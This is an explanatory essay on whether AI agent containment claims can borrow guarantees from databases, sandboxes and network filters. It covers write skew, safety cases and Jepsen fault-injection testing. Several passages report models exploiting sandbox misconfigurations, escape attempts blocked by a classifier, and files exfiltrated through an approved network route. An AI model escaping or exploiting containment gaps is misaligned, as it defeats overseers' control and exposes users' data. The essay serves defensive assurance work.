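# Can AI containment claims rest on the guarantees of databases, sandboxes and networks?

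## What does an AI containment claim borrow from its components?

AI containment means limiting what an AI system can reach and do, regardless of what its model outputs. It has become a practical concern because of AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by calling tools such as a command line, a browser or a company's payment service. The model produces only text. As *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes, a surrounding program called the harness finds the tool requests in that text, checks permissions, runs the tools and returns the results to the model. Much of what confines an agent, makes it wait for permission, stops it or records its actions is therefore conventional software around the model, called the control infrastructure.

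A developer who claims that an agent cannot reach the internet, or that the log holds every action, usually relies on databases, queues, operating-system features and virtual machines that other people wrote and may have tested. How far the claim can be trusted depends on exactly what those suppliers promised.

### The parts

A sandbox is a closed-off environment where the agent's code runs with a restricted view of files and processes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three sandboxes of different strength: a container on Anthropic's own servers for the claude.ai chat app, the operating system's sandboxing features for the coding tool Claude Code, and a full virtual machine for the desktop app Claude Cowork. A network filter at the sandbox's edge limits which outside addresses the code can contact, usually to a list of permitted ones.

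An approval store records which actions a person has allowed. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a tool call that needs review pauses the run. The application saves the run's state, a person approves or rejects the call, and the run resumes from the saved state, possibly much later. An approval is therefore stored data that one program writes and another reads after a delay. Its value also depends on how carefully the person reviews the call. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and looked less closely as they saw more of them.

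The other three parts are a stop flag, an audit log and a workflow engine. A stop flag is a shared value that every worker process reads before it starts anything new. An audit log lists what the agent did. A workflow engine tracks how far a long task has got and resumes it after an interruption. Temporal's *Durable AI*, for example, advertises automatic resumption after a crash, a network timeout or a wait of several days for someone to approve a step.

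Outsiders can find out little about which products have these parts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, but none for four others that act autonomously (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). Nine had documented sandboxing or virtual machines, and ten gave users detailed traces of their actions. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and ran no experiments, so the index shows whether somebody has described a stop button, but not whether the button works under load or while half the network is down.

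### Guarantees come with conditions

A component guarantee is a promise about how one part of a system behaves, valid for a stated version, configuration and set of faults. People tend to quote the promise without those conditions. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, shows how much the conditions can matter.

What a database guarantees depends on its version and configuration. PostgreSQL has a setting named Serializable, the term for the strictest handling of concurrent work. According to *Transaction Isolation*, a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, the same setting provided only snapshot isolation before version 9.1, a weaker guarantee in which each transaction works from a frozen picture of the data. Even in current versions, the default is Read Committed, which is weaker than both, and an application gets Serializable only if its programmers ask for it.

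A guarantee also depends on its fault model, the list of things that may go wrong (crashes, lost messages, wrong clocks) while the guarantee is still meant to hold. PostgreSQL's *Non-Durable Settings* lists ways to make the database faster by giving up some protection against data loss. If an administrator turns off the forced flush to disk, committed data still survives a crash of the database program, but an abrupt crash of the operating system can lose or corrupt it. If the administrator instead lets the database confirm a transaction before its log record has reached the disk, even a crash of the database program can lose recent transactions. The same database may therefore be durable under one kind of crash but not another.

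Confidence in such a promise can be argued or demonstrated. Argued assurance comes from reasoning or documentation, including promises taken over from suppliers. Demonstrated assurance comes from observing the actual system, as configured, under the conditions that matter. An engineer who reads the manual, checks the settings and concludes that the audit log will survive a power cut has argued assurance. If the engineer then cuts the power to the log server during heavy use, restarts it and counts the entries, that provides demonstrated assurance for that server and that sort of failure. Neither kind replaces the other, since argument can cover situations that nobody can stage, while a test can expose a mistaken assumption about a setting. A safety case, which is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe for a given use, normally contains both.

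### Four promises

Much of control infrastructure consists of several programs reading and writing the same data at once. Specialists have precise names for the guarantees that govern these concurrent reads and writes, and for breaches of them. A consistency violation, for example, is an observed result that the guarantees forbid.

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. **Serializability** guarantees that concurrent transactions have the same effect as running them one at a time in some order. In an example from PostgreSQL's manual, a table holds the values 10 and 20 in class 1, and 100 and 200 in class 2. Transaction A adds up class 1 and inserts the result, 30, as a new entry in class 2. At the same time, transaction B adds up class 2 and inserts its result, 300, in class 1. If either transaction had finished before the other began, the second would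 have found a sum of 330. Since neither order yields both 30 and 300, a serializable database must reject one of the two transactions.

**Linearizability** is the guarantee that each operation appears to take effect at one instant between its start and its end. Suppose a bank cancels a stolen card and its system confirms the cancellation at noon. If the card records are linearizable, every shop that checks the card after noon sees it as cancelled.

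Serializability does not require the one-at-a-time order of transactions to match the order of events on the clock, as Jepsen's *Serializability* explains. A serializable database may answer every read as if nothing had been stored yet, in which case the stolen card would keep working. Linearizability, as Jepsen defines it, covers only a single object, and what counts as one object differs from product to product. Developers who need both properties across many records need a stronger guarantee, strict serializability.

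**Durability** is the guarantee that an acknowledged write will not be lost. If a till displays "order saved" and the power fails a second later, the order is still there when the machine restarts.

**Mutual exclusion** is the guarantee that at most one process at a time does a given piece of work. Programmers usually try to enforce it with a lock. For example, two programs that edit the same file take turns holding the lock. Without it, both may read the same old version, and whichever writes last erases the other's change, an error called a lost update.

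A lock shared between machines can fail to stop two programs from writing to the same file. Such locks normally expire after a while, because otherwise a holder that crashed would block everyone else forever. Kleppmann (2016) pointed out that a program can take the lock, freeze for a minute, and then write to the file without detecting that its lock has expired and another program now holds it. This can happen even if the lock service works perfectly. The remedy is for the lock service to issue a higher number with each grant and for the storage system to refuse any write whose number is lower than one it has already accepted. The holder of number 33 then can't write once the holder of number 34 has. Hazelcast, which makes a lock product, acknowledges in its documentation that no lock service can guarantee mutual exclusion in a network without time limits, because a slow process can't be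 distinguished from a dead one from outside.

### An imagined platform with four claims

The following platform is imagined, though each of its parts is of a familiar kind. A company runs several hundred copies of an agent that look after customer accounts. They answer questions, change subscriptions and, with permission, issue refunds. Each copy's code runs in a sandbox behind a network filter. A workflow engine hands out the steps of each task to worker processes, which carry out the actions. Reviewers record their approvals in a database, and one approval covers one action. The company makes four claims about the platform:

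| Claim | Part it relies on | Promise it borrows | A condition that is easy to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No sensitive action runs without a recorded approval | Approval store | Serializability | The database runs at its strictest level, which may not be the default |
| B. After a stop order, no new action starts | Stop flag | Linearizability | Workers read the flag itself and never an older copy |
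| C. Every action is in the log | Audit log | Durability | The database acknowledges an entry only once it is safely on disk |
| D. The agent cannot reach the internet | Sandbox and network filter | Isolation: no way out except through the filter, and only to listed addresses | The listed addresses offer nothing beyond the intended use |

None of the promises in the third column is about AI, approvals or stopping. A database supplier makes a promise about transactions, and the platform developer, not the supplier, infers from it that "no sensitive action runs without a recorded approval".

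### How claim A can fail without an attacker

A reviewer approves one refund of 500 euros, and the database stores this as approval 7. The workflow engine gives the step to worker 1, which is slow to respond, so the engine stops waiting and gives the step to worker 2. Retrying is reasonable, but the engine can't determine from a timeout what happened to the first request. According to Antithesis' *A distributed systems reliability glossary*, the request may never have arrived, may have gone through without an acknowledgement, or may still be under way and take effect five minutes later. In this case, worker 1 is still running. Both workers follow the same rule, which looks correct: check for payments already charged to the approval and, if there are none, record one, commit the transaction and send the money.

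| Moment | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks for payments under approval 7, finds none | |
| 2 | | Looks for payments under approval 7, finds none |
| 3 | Records payment 501 under approval 7 | |
| 4 | | Records payment 502 under approval 7 |
| 5 | Commits and pays 500 euros | Commits and pays 500 euros |

The customer receives 1,000 euros. One of the two payments has no approval of its own, so claim A is false. This happens even though the model did nothing unusual, nobody attacked the platform, and either worker would have worked correctly on its own.

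This pattern is called write skew. Jepsen's *A5B (Write Skew)* illustrates it with two electricians who work on the same panel. Each sees that 160 of the panel's 200 amps are in use and adds a 30-amp circuit, so the panel ends up carrying 220. No serial order can explain such a result. Worker 1 did not see worker 2's payment, so in any one-at-a-time order worker 1 must have gone first, but worker 2 did not see worker 1's payment either, so worker 2 must also have gone first. Snapshot isolation allows this because it only stops two transactions from changing the same record, and the workers added two different records.

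On PostgreSQL the outcome therefore hangs on a setting. Under the default level both workers commit. They also both commit under Repeatable Read, which is the manual's name for snapshot isolation, although in the stricter academic definition that Jepsen uses, a level of the same name forbids write skew. Under Serializable, PostgreSQL rolls one transaction back with an error, and the worker is supposed to try again, whereupon it finds the first payment and stops. (A rule that no two payments may carry the same approval number would also do here, provided someone thought to add it.)

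Even then, the manual requires users to ensure that their programs don't treat data as valid until the transaction that read it has committed. If the workers sent the money before committing, the database would correctly reject one of the records, but the customer would still have both refunds.

There is some evidence from a closely related problem on how often agents would run into this. Mraz and colleagues gave four programming tasks to teams of agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and varied how strictly the software coordinated them. In a task that involved changing a shared component of a code base, agents that ran one after another succeeded without errors. Running them in parallel, with only the order of tasks enforced, cut the time by about 40%, but agents overwrote each other's edits or relied on code that another agent had removed. A repaired plan that also respected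 these data dependencies succeeded with both models and was still 1.23 times as fast as working in sequence. Four tasks with five runs each are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the conflicts were over files rather than approvals. But they arose in routine work, and the researchers argue that a better model would not have prevented them, since each agent acted correctly on its own.

### Two separate questions

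The refund went wrong because the database, as configured, did not provide the guarantee that claim A needed. The first thing to ask about any containment claim is whether each component's guarantee holds in the version being used, with its current settings, and under the faults that will actually occur. A guarantee can still fail when the settings are correct, because suppliers' software has bugs too. Jepsen, a research group that compares the behaviour of databases and queues with their documentation, has been finding such bugs for years.

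Even if the promise is true and the database has no faults, the containment claim may not follow. Suppose the reviewers' decisions are stored in a separate service. An agent reads an approval, reasons for half a minute and then submits the action, but the reviewer has withdrawn the approval in the meantime. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) works through a case like this. The database orders its own reads and writes correctly and accepts the transaction, because the account that submits it still has permission to write. Serializability covers only the data inside the database, so it doesn't account for the withdrawal.

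Deployed products have had failures of this kind. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected seventeen security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In twelve, the approval did not cover the action that the agent carried out, although nothing had changed in between. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed, for example when a script was rewritten. The collection does not show how common the problem is, since it contains only faults that someone found and published. Still, a perfect approval store would not have prevented the first twelve failures, because it would have returned a genuine approval for a different action.

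The other claims have similar gaps. Durability protects a log entry once the database acknowledges it, but does not cover an action that no program submitted to the log. The gap in claim D has appeared in a real case, when Anthropic's network filter for Claude Cowork let traffic through to an approved address, as designed, and a user's files left by that route. The filter's design relied on the false assumption that an approved destination can serve only approved purposes. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the engineers wrote. They add that the virtual machine software from suppliers proved dependable, and that the filter they had built themselves failed. More testing of the borrowed parts would therefore not have found the problem.

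## How do written safety cases treat infrastructure they have not tested?

A developer who relies on a supplier's guarantee should be able to write down what the supplier promised and why that promise supports the containment claim, usually in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator set goals and left the operator to argue, with evidence, that the plant met them, rather than prescribing how to build it. Offshore oil, the railways and high-rise housing later adopted safety cases too, each after its own disaster. AI developers began to take up the idea in earnest around 2024.

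### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of element in a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of an object. Evidence is a trustworthy record of facts, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

To support the claim that every action on the imagined platform is in the log, the developer might argue that each worker writes an entry and waits for the database to acknowledge it before acting, and that the database never loses an acknowledged entry. As evidence, the developer offers the workers' source code and a test in which 10,000 actions produced 10,000 entries. This is decent evidence about the workers but very weak evidence about the database, because nothing crashed during the test.

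The developer can now treat "the database never loses an acknowledged entry" as a further claim and look for evidence, or label it an assumption. Goal Structuring Notation, a flow-chart format that is standard for safety cases in Britain, has a symbol for assumptions, and by convention a statement in that symbol needs no evidence. This is legitimate, since every argument has to stop somewhere. But the argument can also depend on assumptions that nobody has written down, and the diagram will look complete without them. In this case, the test result counts only if the live database has the same settings as the test database, and the argument works only if agents can act only through a worker.

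### The step for everything that is not the AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out an early method for AI developers, which later work at the UK's AI Security Institute built on. It has six steps:

1. Describe the whole system, including its models, other software and people, and the proposed deployment.
2. Break down "it won't cause a catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers.
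3. Justify the assumptions about the deployment setting.
4. Divide the system into subsystems, for example an agent together with the classifier that monitors it.
5. Estimate the risk that a subsystem causes one of those outcomes on its own.
6. Estimate the risk from subsystems acting together.

In Clymer and colleagues' framework, guarantees borrowed from infrastructure belong in the third step, which covers every claim that doesn't depend on how the AI behaves. They give this step one short paragraph. Their example is the claim that outsiders will not steal the model's weights without help from an AI system, and they suggest that independent auditors check it by attacking the developer's security. Elsewhere they mention the assumption that companies allowed to fine-tune a model will follow the terms of service. These examples all concern people who might misbehave, not ordinary software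 that loses data or returns an old value while nobody is attacking it.

The later steps are unlikely to catch such a fault. If developers argue that restrictions make an agent safe, Clymer and colleagues ask them to show that neither users nor models can evade those restrictions. A red team plays the attacker and looks for the best strategy. But the double refund on the imagined platform involved no strategy, so a red team might never look for it.

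The method can show how much such an omission matters. Developers can give each claim a probability and combine two claims that must both hold with the rule P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). Let B be "the sandbox leaves only the permitted routes open" and A be "the agent can't cause a catastrophe by the permitted routes". If the developer is 99% sure of B, they can be at most 99% sure of both, however good the evidence for A. The argument doesn't cover the remaining 1%, which is ten times the 0.1% risk of catastrophe that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable threshold. Another open route would not necessarily lead to a catastrophe, but the developer needs a separate argument to show that it wouldn't.

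### A robot maker's list of things it does not assure

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a more recent draft safety case that goes further in marking where its assurance ends. The case is for RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write product software. The top claim is that, over three months, the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm is below 1 in 10,000, where unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

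The draft names the things that the case relies on but does not assure:

- the Gemini 2.5 agent as supplied (RobotCorp assures only its own configured version)
- the internet and the wider network
- RobotCorp's corporate functions
- the legal and regulatory environment
- the person who makes the decision

Barrett and colleagues think nobody can understand a safety case without knowing what system it describes. In their view, the description should state what lies inside the assured boundary, what belongs to the environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the claim applies. They also treat full assurance of RobotCorp's cybersecurity as out of scope.

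That last exclusion matters more than it seems to, because the case depends heavily on checking the agent's code before it enters the product. Barrett and colleagues define the adversary for these checks as a programmer at least as good as RobotCorp's best reviewer, who has read the whole code base but "cannot write to the verification environment or the traceability record". The verification environment is where the checking tools run. The traceability record links every change to an approved requirement, and RobotCorp uses it to find and withdraw everything the agent contributed if it catches the agent scheming. The definition of the adversary therefore assumes that access controls protect both the environment and the record, and a reader could easily take this assumption for a fact. The draft plans three kinds of evidence for the checking tools, none of which directly addresses the write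 protection: where the code's dependencies came from, whether the tools all miss the same defects, and how the tools fare against repeated red-team attempts.

Change control has a similar gap because the rule, as written, does not cover upgrades to the database behind the traceability record. A new model version, a new scaffold (the software around the model) or a new set of permissions suspends the agent's right to merge code until RobotCorp has repeated its checks.

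Barrett and colleagues handled another inherited assumption better. In the safety case they started from, Google DeepMind assumed that oversight designed for human employees would work equally well against an AI. Barrett and colleagues found that nobody had quantified this assumption or made any measurement relevant to it. They withdrew it because "an argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case", and replaced it with a testable target, the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that the checks must catch. They also point out that customers who buy the model do not get Google's internal oversight, so a claim that depends on that oversight does not carry over to them.

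The trial was small, with four people working on it for twelve weeks. Most of the evidence in the draft is marked "to be gathered". The team ended up changing the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls.

### What safety engineers object to

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI safety cases with those of older industries and find that AI developers have adopted the name more than the practice. Their main criticism is that AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished system is safe to release because the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers reduced the risks at every stage of design, rather than because the planes passed flight tests. They want a case that begins with development and continues until the system is retired. They also criticise a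 published template in which a claim about cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough.

Infrastructure settings and versions keep changing after release, so a customer can't assume that the configuration described in a safety case is still the one in use. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem for models, which a supplier may update without the customer having any control over the change. A company that rents its database from a cloud provider is in much the same position.

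Habli and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in 2025, the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument. They place safety arguments about an AI model under an argument about the system that uses the model, and they place that system argument under an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. The system level matters most for infrastructure. At that level, engineers start from hazards and derive requirements for the whole system, both within and outside its intended operating conditions.

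One example of the BIG argument concerns a satellite with a neural network that detects wildfires and alerts a ground station. The hazard is that the fire services miss a fire, so one requirement is that they hear about a fire within three hours of its start. Even if the neural network is accurate, a delay between the satellite and the fire station can break that requirement. Starting from the hazard therefore makes the safety case cover the communications equipment, which an evaluation of the model alone would leave out. But the BIG argument is a template, so the developer still has to supply evidence that a particular link or database is reliable.

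### What one laboratory claims, and on what evidence

Anthropic has written several documents that come close to safety cases, but it calls them risk reports. Bowman (2025) explains why in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the first of these reports. In other fields, "safety case" often implies rigorous methods backed by decades of failure statistics, and AI safety has nothing comparable yet.

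In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argues that there is no significant danger of Claude Opus 4.6 acting on its own in ways that help cause a catastrophe. The safeguards it lists include automatic monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, monitoring of proposed code changes, and security controls on the model's weights, so its argument makes claims about infrastructure as well as the model. In a later report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged them harmless at that model's level of ability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

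Outsiders have checked some of this. A researcher from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. The researcher found weaknesses, though METR (2026) judged that current models would find them very hard to exploit. This is demonstrated assurance, although the results were mixed. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a different part of Anthropic's February reporting, on the risk from automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

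Anthropic's most specific statements about sandboxes and networks are in a blog post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which it published after its models reached real computer systems during tests.

| What Anthropic states | What it offers in support |
|---|---|
| In recent internal evaluations that used its own sandbox tools, no model broke through the boundary to reach forbidden resources | Automated monitors went through the transcripts. They also found misconfigurations that models had made use of, without compromising anything outside |
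| High-risk internal cyber sandboxes now have more robust isolation | An account of ongoing tests in which models try to escape, without results |
| A classifier blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the action runs | A description of what happens after it flags an attempt |
| Computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default | The statement itself |

Only the first row reports a finding. The transcripts are evidence that models did not get out, which is weaker than evidence that the sandbox would have stopped a determined attempt. Some settings also differed from what the company had intended. Anthropic concedes that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, the correct setup of each test environment. It now wants evaluators to verify the configuration before every cyber evaluation rather than rely on a written assumption that it is correct.

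A safety case diagram can make support look stronger than it is by showing safeguards as separate supports when a single fault could defeat them all, which is called a common-cause failure. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains an example. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a flag meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking of harmful content and the logging for contractors' chats. A safety case could easily have listed these as two supports, since the filter stops harmful requests and the log lets reviewers find any that get through. When Anthropic later had a model reread the human side of the chats, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

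### How older industries borrow parts

Manufacturers of cars, trains and industrial plant also base safety arguments on components made by other companies. They have developed several ways to keep a supplier's guarantee together with the conditions under which it holds.

In a modular safety case, each part of the system has its own argument. A contract between two modules records the claim one relies on, the claim the other provides, and the conditions under which the two match. For the imagined platform, the refund module relies on the claim that no approval can pay out twice. The database module provides serializable transactions, for a given version at the strictest setting. The contract would add that workers must not send money until their transaction has committed. Someone who fills in the contract and then finds the database at its default setting can see the mismatch before any customer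 receives 1,000 euros. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a similar, machine-readable scheme for AI. Each safety property is recorded with its evidence and its context, such as the version of a software library. An automatic check then blocks any deployment that falls short of the policy, but it can only take account of the properties and contexts that somebody has recorded.

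ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, has a category called Safety Element out of Context for parts that a supplier develops without knowing which car they will go into. The supplier must write down its assumptions about the car, such as how quickly another unit will react to a warning signal. The carmaker must then check each assumption against the real vehicle and deal with any that are false. Barrett and colleagues name two similar documents: the safety manual under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and the "safety application conditions" of the railway standard EN 50129. They want AI developers to supply a document like these with their models. Database suppliers already publish many of the relevant conditions in their manuals, but a platform developer can install the software without checking any of them.

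A safety case can also cite a component's history. IEC 61508 allows a "proven in use" argument, in which operating experience replaces some of the evidence about how the component was developed. The experience must be with the same specific component, under the same or sufficiently similar conditions of use, and the records must be good enough to show that dangerous faults are rare.

Decades of use across many thousands of installations are good evidence that a popular database is free of faults that people notice, but much poorer evidence that it is free of rare consistency violations. A database that silently drops one of two conflicting changes produces no error message, so its owner may never know there is a fault to report. Many installations also use the default settings, so their history is of little help to a platform that depends on the strictest one.

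A safety case can miss a hazard when the people preparing it rely on a good history instead of analysis. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his 2009 review of the accident, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed already that the Nimrod was safe, because the type had flown successfully for some thirty years. Their work became paperwork to confirm that assumption, and it missed the fire hazard it should have found.

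### False confidence or exposed assumptions

Critics see Nimrod as a sign of a wider problem with safety cases. Clymer and colleagues report that Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, objects that such arguments often leave out important considerations and that evaluators may not notice the gap. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to collect reasons why it is. Feakins and colleagues cite a similar worry from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but they acknowledge critics' point that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking, and say that industries adopt them because the idea seems sensible.

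Haddon-Cave himself proposed "risk cases", which would direct attention to what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a risk case to oppose each developer's safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. The ministry's rejection doesn't settle whether an opposing document would help with AI, where the developer usually knows far more than any evaluator.

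Defenders of safety cases argue that writing one forces people to ask questions they would otherwise skip. Bowman gives an example from the preparation of Anthropic's first report. The team described nine routes by which a model might cause a catastrophe, then asked for each one who would notice, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond. This took conversations with hundreds of people. The team discovered that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, was "load bearing" in two or three of the nine routes. Publishing the reports can also help. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), at first doubted their value but changed his mind because the August 2026 edition disclosed alarming facts that the company could have kept private.

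The file-permissions problem is evidence for the defence, but the questioning uncovered it, and a team that only filled in a template would probably have missed it. The questioning is also limited to the parts of a system that people think to include. Anthropic had been through this exercise more than once before the summer of 2026, and still wrote in August that its work on containment and monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

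Both sides therefore seem right, but about different assumptions. Writing a safety case can expose a hidden assumption if the writers trace what would happen in a failure. But listing an assumption doesn't make it true, and a neat list may discourage readers from asking whether its assumptions hold. The rule that Barrett and colleagues applied to human oversight also makes sense for infrastructure: an assumption should be kept only if some observation could show it to be false. An engineer can easily test "clusters block all outbound traffic by default" by trying to open a connection from each cluster. Testing "the database never loses an acknowledged entry" requires crashing machines and disrupting networks at the worst possible moments, then comparing what the database acknowledged with what it kept.

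## How does fault-injection testing check a guarantee?

Fault injection means deliberately causing crashes, network failures and other faults during a test to see whether a guarantee still holds. Jepsen has examined databases and queues this way since 2013, using an open-source test library of the same name.

### A test from start to finish

According to Jepsen's *Analysis*, the testers first read the supplier's documentation to find out exactly what the product promises. They then write a test for that promise. A full analysis usually takes four to twelve weeks. Each run of the test goes through the same steps:

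1. A control machine logs into several others, usually five to ten, and installs the product on them.
2. Client processes send the product random operations, such as reads, writes and whole transactions.
3. Meanwhile a separate process, the nemesis, injects faults. It can cut network links, pause or kill programs, change clocks and damage files.
4. The library records the start and end of every operation in a history.
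5. A checker compares the history with a model of the promised behaviour and reports any result that the model forbids.

Jepsen does not need source code. It runs the same programs that customers install, so any violation it finds could also occur in real use. The method is less useful to a developer who rents a hosted database, because injecting faults requires control over the machines. Jepsen has tested a few hosted databases, including one of Amazon's, but generally without injecting faults.

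Small choices in the design of a test can hide a fault. *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (Kingsbury, 2025) gives an example from an analysis of TigerBeetle, a database for financial transfers. TigerBeetle's client software connects to every server but tends to send all its requests to one, so a test would rarely reveal that another server was returning old data. Kingsbury therefore also ran tests in which each client could reach only one server. A test of the stop flag on the imagined platform would need the same precaution, because if every worker happens to read from the server that received the stop order, the test will miss an outdated flag on any other server.

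### When nobody knows whether a write happened

Suppose the company behind the imagined platform tests claim C, that every action is in the log. Clients write 10,000 numbered entries while the nemesis kills servers and cuts links. The database acknowledges 9,940 entries, rejects 15 and fails to answer the other 45 requests in time. After the faults end, a client reads the whole log. It must contain all 9,940 acknowledged entries and none of the 15 rejected ones. If even one acknowledged entry is missing, durability failed.

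The 45 timeouts are harder to judge. Antithesis calls a rejection a definite error, because the operation certainly did not happen. It calls a timeout an indefinite error, because the operation may or may not have happened, as in the double refund. If the checker counted timeouts as failures, it would raise a false alarm whenever one of those entries appeared in the log, and if it counted them as successes, it would report entries as lost that had never reached the database. It must therefore accept any number of the 45, so a correct log can hold from 9,940 to 9,985 entries.

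According to *Knossos*, the documentation of an older Jepsen checker, every operation in a Jepsen history ends as "ok", "fail" or "info", and "info" means that the outcome is unknown. A later read can show whether such an operation took effect. If a client tries to write the value 3, the request times out, and another client then reads 3, the write must have taken effect, provided nobody else wrote a 3.

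Software can also create this uncertainty needlessly. If a server refuses a connection, the request has certainly not run. But Kingsbury found that TigerBeetle's client keeps retrying without reporting this error to the application, which eventually gives up without knowing whether its transfer went through. A refund worker in that position would have to guess whether to pay again.

Timeouts also make a history much harder to check. An operation with an unknown outcome stays open until the end of the test, because it could still take effect at any moment. *Elle* (Kingsbury and Alvaro, 2020) reports that tens of thousands of operations may be open at once. A checker that searches for a valid order may have to consider every arrangement of the open operations, and just ten operations have more than 3.6 million. The Knossos checker, which works roughly this way, often ran out of time or memory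 after a few hundred transactions.

### How Elle finds a contradiction

Kingsbury and Alvaro built a checker, Elle, that avoids this search. It works out which transactions must have come before which others, and then checks whether those conclusions contradict each other. Transaction A must come before transaction B in any one-at-a-time order if one of the following holds:

- B replaced a version of some data that A wrote (a write dependency).
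- B read a version that A wrote (a read dependency).
- A read a version that B then replaced (an anti-dependency).

Elle treats each transaction as a point and each dependency as an arrow from the earlier transaction to the later one. If the arrows form a cycle, every transaction in it would have to come before itself, so running the transactions one at a time, in any order, could not have produced the history.

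Clients can't see versions. If one transaction sets a value to 1 and another sets it to 2, nothing in the history shows which came first. Kingsbury and Alvaro solved this by testing with lists. Clients only append numbers to a list, and they use each number once. If a client reads [1, 2, 3], the list must have been empty, then [1], then [1, 2], then [1, 2, 3]. Because only one transaction appended 2, Elle can identify the transaction that produced [1, 2]. Most databases can store such a list, if necessary as comma-separated text.

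The following history comes from their test of TiDB, a database that was supposed to provide snapshot isolation. The table omits an append to another list because it isn't part of the contradiction.

| Transaction | What the client recorded |
|---|---|
| T1 | Read the list as [2, 1], then appended 4 |
| T2 | Appended 5 |
| T3 | Read the list as [2, 1, 5, 4] |

1. T3's read shows the order of the versions: [2, 1], then [2, 1, 5], then [2, 1, 5, 4].
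2. T2 appended 5, so it produced [2, 1, 5]. T1 appended 4, so it produced [2, 1, 5, 4].
3. T1 read [2, 1], and T2 replaced that version. T1 must therefore have come before T2.
4. T1 replaced [2, 1, 5], which T2 had written. T2 must therefore have come before T1.

No one-at-a-time order can satisfy both of the last two conclusions, so the history is not serializable. The proof depends on T3's read, because without it the 4 might have entered the list before the 5, and T1 could have come first.

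The cycle also violates TiDB's weaker guarantee, snapshot isolation. The database should have cancelled T1 because T2 had changed the same list since T1 read it. Instead, TiDB automatically retried T1, applying its writes again and ignoring the conflict. If the list had held the payments under one approval, T1 would have represented a worker that saw payments 2 and 1, missed payment 5 and recorded payment 4 anyway.

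The kinds of arrow in a cycle determine which guarantees it breaks. Snapshot isolation forbids a cycle with exactly one anti-dependency, such as the one in TiDB. The double refund on the imagined platform would produce a cycle of two anti-dependencies, which only serializability forbids.

Elle can also add an arrow wherever one transaction finished before another began, and claim B needs these arrows. Suppose a worker reads the stop flag after the stop order is complete and still finds it unset. The read must come before the stop order because it returned the old value, but it began after the stop order finished. Elle would report a cycle, although the history is serializable if real-time order is ignored.

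### How far to trust a reported violation

Kingsbury and Alvaro argue that Elle is sound, meaning that it raises no false alarms. Clients see only part of what happens in a database, so many internal histories may fit what they recorded. The soundness theorem applies if Elle can trace every version that clients read back to exactly one recorded write at each step. Under that condition, every internal history that fits the record contains either the cycle Elle reports or a more basic fault, such as a committed transaction that read data from a cancelled one, so the database has misbehaved either way.

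The paper only summarises the proof, and the checker's current documentation, Jepsen's *Elle*, describes a formal version as "nowhere-near-complete". The documentation advises users to check reported violations by hand, which is usually feasible because Elle lists only the few transactions in the cycle, and a reader can repeat the argument as above.

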